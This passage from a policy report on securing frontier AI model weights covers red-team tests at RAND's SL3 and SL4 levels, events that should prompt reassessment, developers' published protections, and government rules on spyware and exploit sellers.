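- **A cooperating employee.** Someone with access to the weights follows the team's instructions within agreed limits. Only a few managers know about the test.

The team should try to copy a decoy file that is as large as the real weights and equally well guarded. The developer then records how far the team got, how long staff took to notice and how much data got out before they stopped it. A further test should give the team both an employee's help and a zero-day.

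For SL3, RAND recommends testing by a well-funded, elite outside team with access to the system's design and code, employee logins, and anything else it requests to help it test another part of the system. The team tests each layer separately, and the whole system fails if any layer does. Because the testers learn so much about the defences, the developer should vet them as carefully as its own staff.

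SL4 adds two tests that a developer could adopt early because they hardly affect daily work. In one, software inside the protected storage keeps trying to contact the internet. In the other, specialists start with access to the server that holds the weights and look for ways to get data out. Both test exfiltration directly, even if no red team gets that far from outside.

A few failed attacks are weak evidence of safety. If a red team failed in ten independent attempts, its chance of success in each attempt could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. An assessor should also look at why the attempts failed. An attack that stopped because a second person refused approval is more reassuring than one that stopped because the team ran out of time.

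### When to assess again

Some events would undermine an assessment enough to justify a new one straight away:

- **A crime group uses an exploit chain for unpatched flaws against one chosen, well-defended company.** RAND describes an operation that used four zero-days to spy on employees of the security company Kaspersky. If a criminal gang were behind a similar attack, a developer could no longer assume that gangs use such tools mainly on easy targets.
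- **A non-state group steals closed weights from a leading developer.** Other developers should check whether the same method would work on them.
- **A court case or sanctions notice shows that a broker or state contractor repeatedly sold zero-days to a gang.** A steady supply would bring the buyer closer to OC4.
- **An open-weight model takes over a network defended by human staff as well as software.** Gangs could then run many capable attacks without hiring skilled hackers.
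- **An employee with access to the weights receives a serious bribe offer.** The developer should assume that the recruiter has approached others.
- **A much smaller model gains dangerous capabilities.** RAND notes that data limits might then stop being practical, because a thief could remove the weights quickly.
- **The developer gives a partner a copy of the weights, or opens a new data centre.** The earlier tests didn't cover the new location.

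A developer should also review its assessment at least every six months, because many purchases stay secret and AISI estimates that AI hacking ability has been doubling in less than six months.

### What developers report

Anthropic has published more detail than most developers about how it protects weights. In May 2025, its *Activating ASL3 protections* described requiring two people to approve access to weights, controlling changes more tightly, and letting computers run only approved programs. It also announced "preliminary" limits on outgoing data. The program restrictions and data limits resemble SL4 measures, so Anthropic has gone beyond SL3 in some respects, but it hasn't published enough detail to compare its data limits with those RAND proposed.

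In its accompanying report, Anthropic said its first implementation of these measures would "almost certainly not be perfect". A statement from 2025 is also weak evidence of protection in late 2026, after more than a year of new models, staff and data centres.

No leading developer appears to have said publicly in 2026 that it has reached SL3 or SL4, and no outside evaluator appears to have publicly confirmed either level. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's current policies describe the protection they promise or recommend, not test results. AISI and Irregular tested how well AI models attack networks, so their results don't show how well developers guard their own. Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret, but they could publish the date of the last outside test, the kinds of attacker it simulated and whether any serious problem remains unfixed.

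*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to make developers prove their security, drawing on seven US systems for enforcing security standards in sectors such as nuclear power and health care. A law with government inspections and penetration tests would achieve the most security but burden companies most. Security conditions for selling to the US government would bind only developers that want its business. An industry-run certificate would burden companies even less, but they might set a low standard to attract members.

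Voluntary cooperation is the weakest option, although Mitch and colleagues think the government could still help by offering developers penetration tests and staff vetting. They consider strict government standards justified if decision-makers believe that frontier AI could eventually cause a catastrophe. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must treat AI companies' security as a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision". A company bears only part of the harm from a theft, so it may spend too little on prevention. That is a good argument for outside inspection even at SL3, as well as for requiring SL4.

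### Rules for sellers

Governments can also try to keep hacking tools away from criminals. Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to limit the spread and misuse of commercial spyware, exploits and hacking services. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) is "voluntary and non-binding" and covers how governments regulate, buy and use these tools. Twenty-one governments supported the code at its launch in April 2025, according to the French Foreign Ministry, and 27 did by July 2026.

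The code has no way to hold governments to their promises. In *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*, Panagiotopoulos (2026) reports that Israel and India, where important sellers are based, were not taking part. Critics told him that the process helps make spyware use seem normal. The biggest gap for weight security is that the process does not address the need for binding rules to stop non-state groups from acquiring the tools.

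In November 2026 the process produced voluntary guidelines for companies, under which sellers should check who really owns a customer. According to Dnews' *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware*, the guidelines also call for contracts that forbid unapproved resale, and they cover middlemen and investors as well as manufacturers. Ownership checks could expose a gang's front company, and resale bans might reduce second-hand deals like the one Google suspects in the Coruna case. But only 14 of the 43 countries at the conference signed.

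The guidelines carry no penalties. Computertrends' *Británie a Francie představily první pravidla pro firmy obchodující s hackerskými nástroji* reports that enforcement depends on pressure from governments, which buy the tools and license their export. That pressure could influence a company that needs Western customers, but it would have little effect on a broker like Operation Zero, which avoided NATO countries even before the US sanctions. The Record reported a similar criticism that the companies taking part in the process were not the ones causing concern.

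Export controls, which require a company to get permission before selling abroad, have moved at least some of the trade elsewhere. *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) describes InReach, a reseller that the Israeli spyware maker QuaDream founded to sell its product outside Israel and get around EU controls. The article draws on the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts*, a study of middlemen based partly on expert interviews. Middlemen typically add 10 to 15 per cent to the price of an exploit. At that rate, a $200,000 exploit would cost at most $230,000, an increase that a gang with an OC3 budget could easily afford.

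Spyware production may be moving too. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Indo-Pacific Could Shape Control of the Growing Spyware Market* links the growth of new suppliers in India partly to stricter rules in Europe. It also says that Mexican cartels and groups linked to Islamic State have shown how commercially available tools can support surveillance. This is further evidence of demand, but the article doesn't show that the cartels or the Islamic State-linked groups obtained state-grade spyware.

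US trade restrictions seem to have hurt the Israeli spyware maker Candiru without putting it out of business. Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *How Little We Know About Spyware Makers' Government Ties*, reports that Candiru hired lobbyists to get off the restricted list, which suggests the restrictions did some harm. In April 2025 an American firm bought Candiru for $30 million, reportedly to bypass the sanctions.

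It is unclear from these cases how many sales the rules prevented, because a deal that never happens rarely leaves a public record. The rules may well stop buyers without good contacts, including some terrorist organisations, while a gang that already knows a broker or reseller finds another route. Developers should therefore not lower their protection when a seller is sanctioned or a government signs a code. Governments could do more by making ownership checks and resale bans legal conditions of an export licence and penalising sellers that ignore them.
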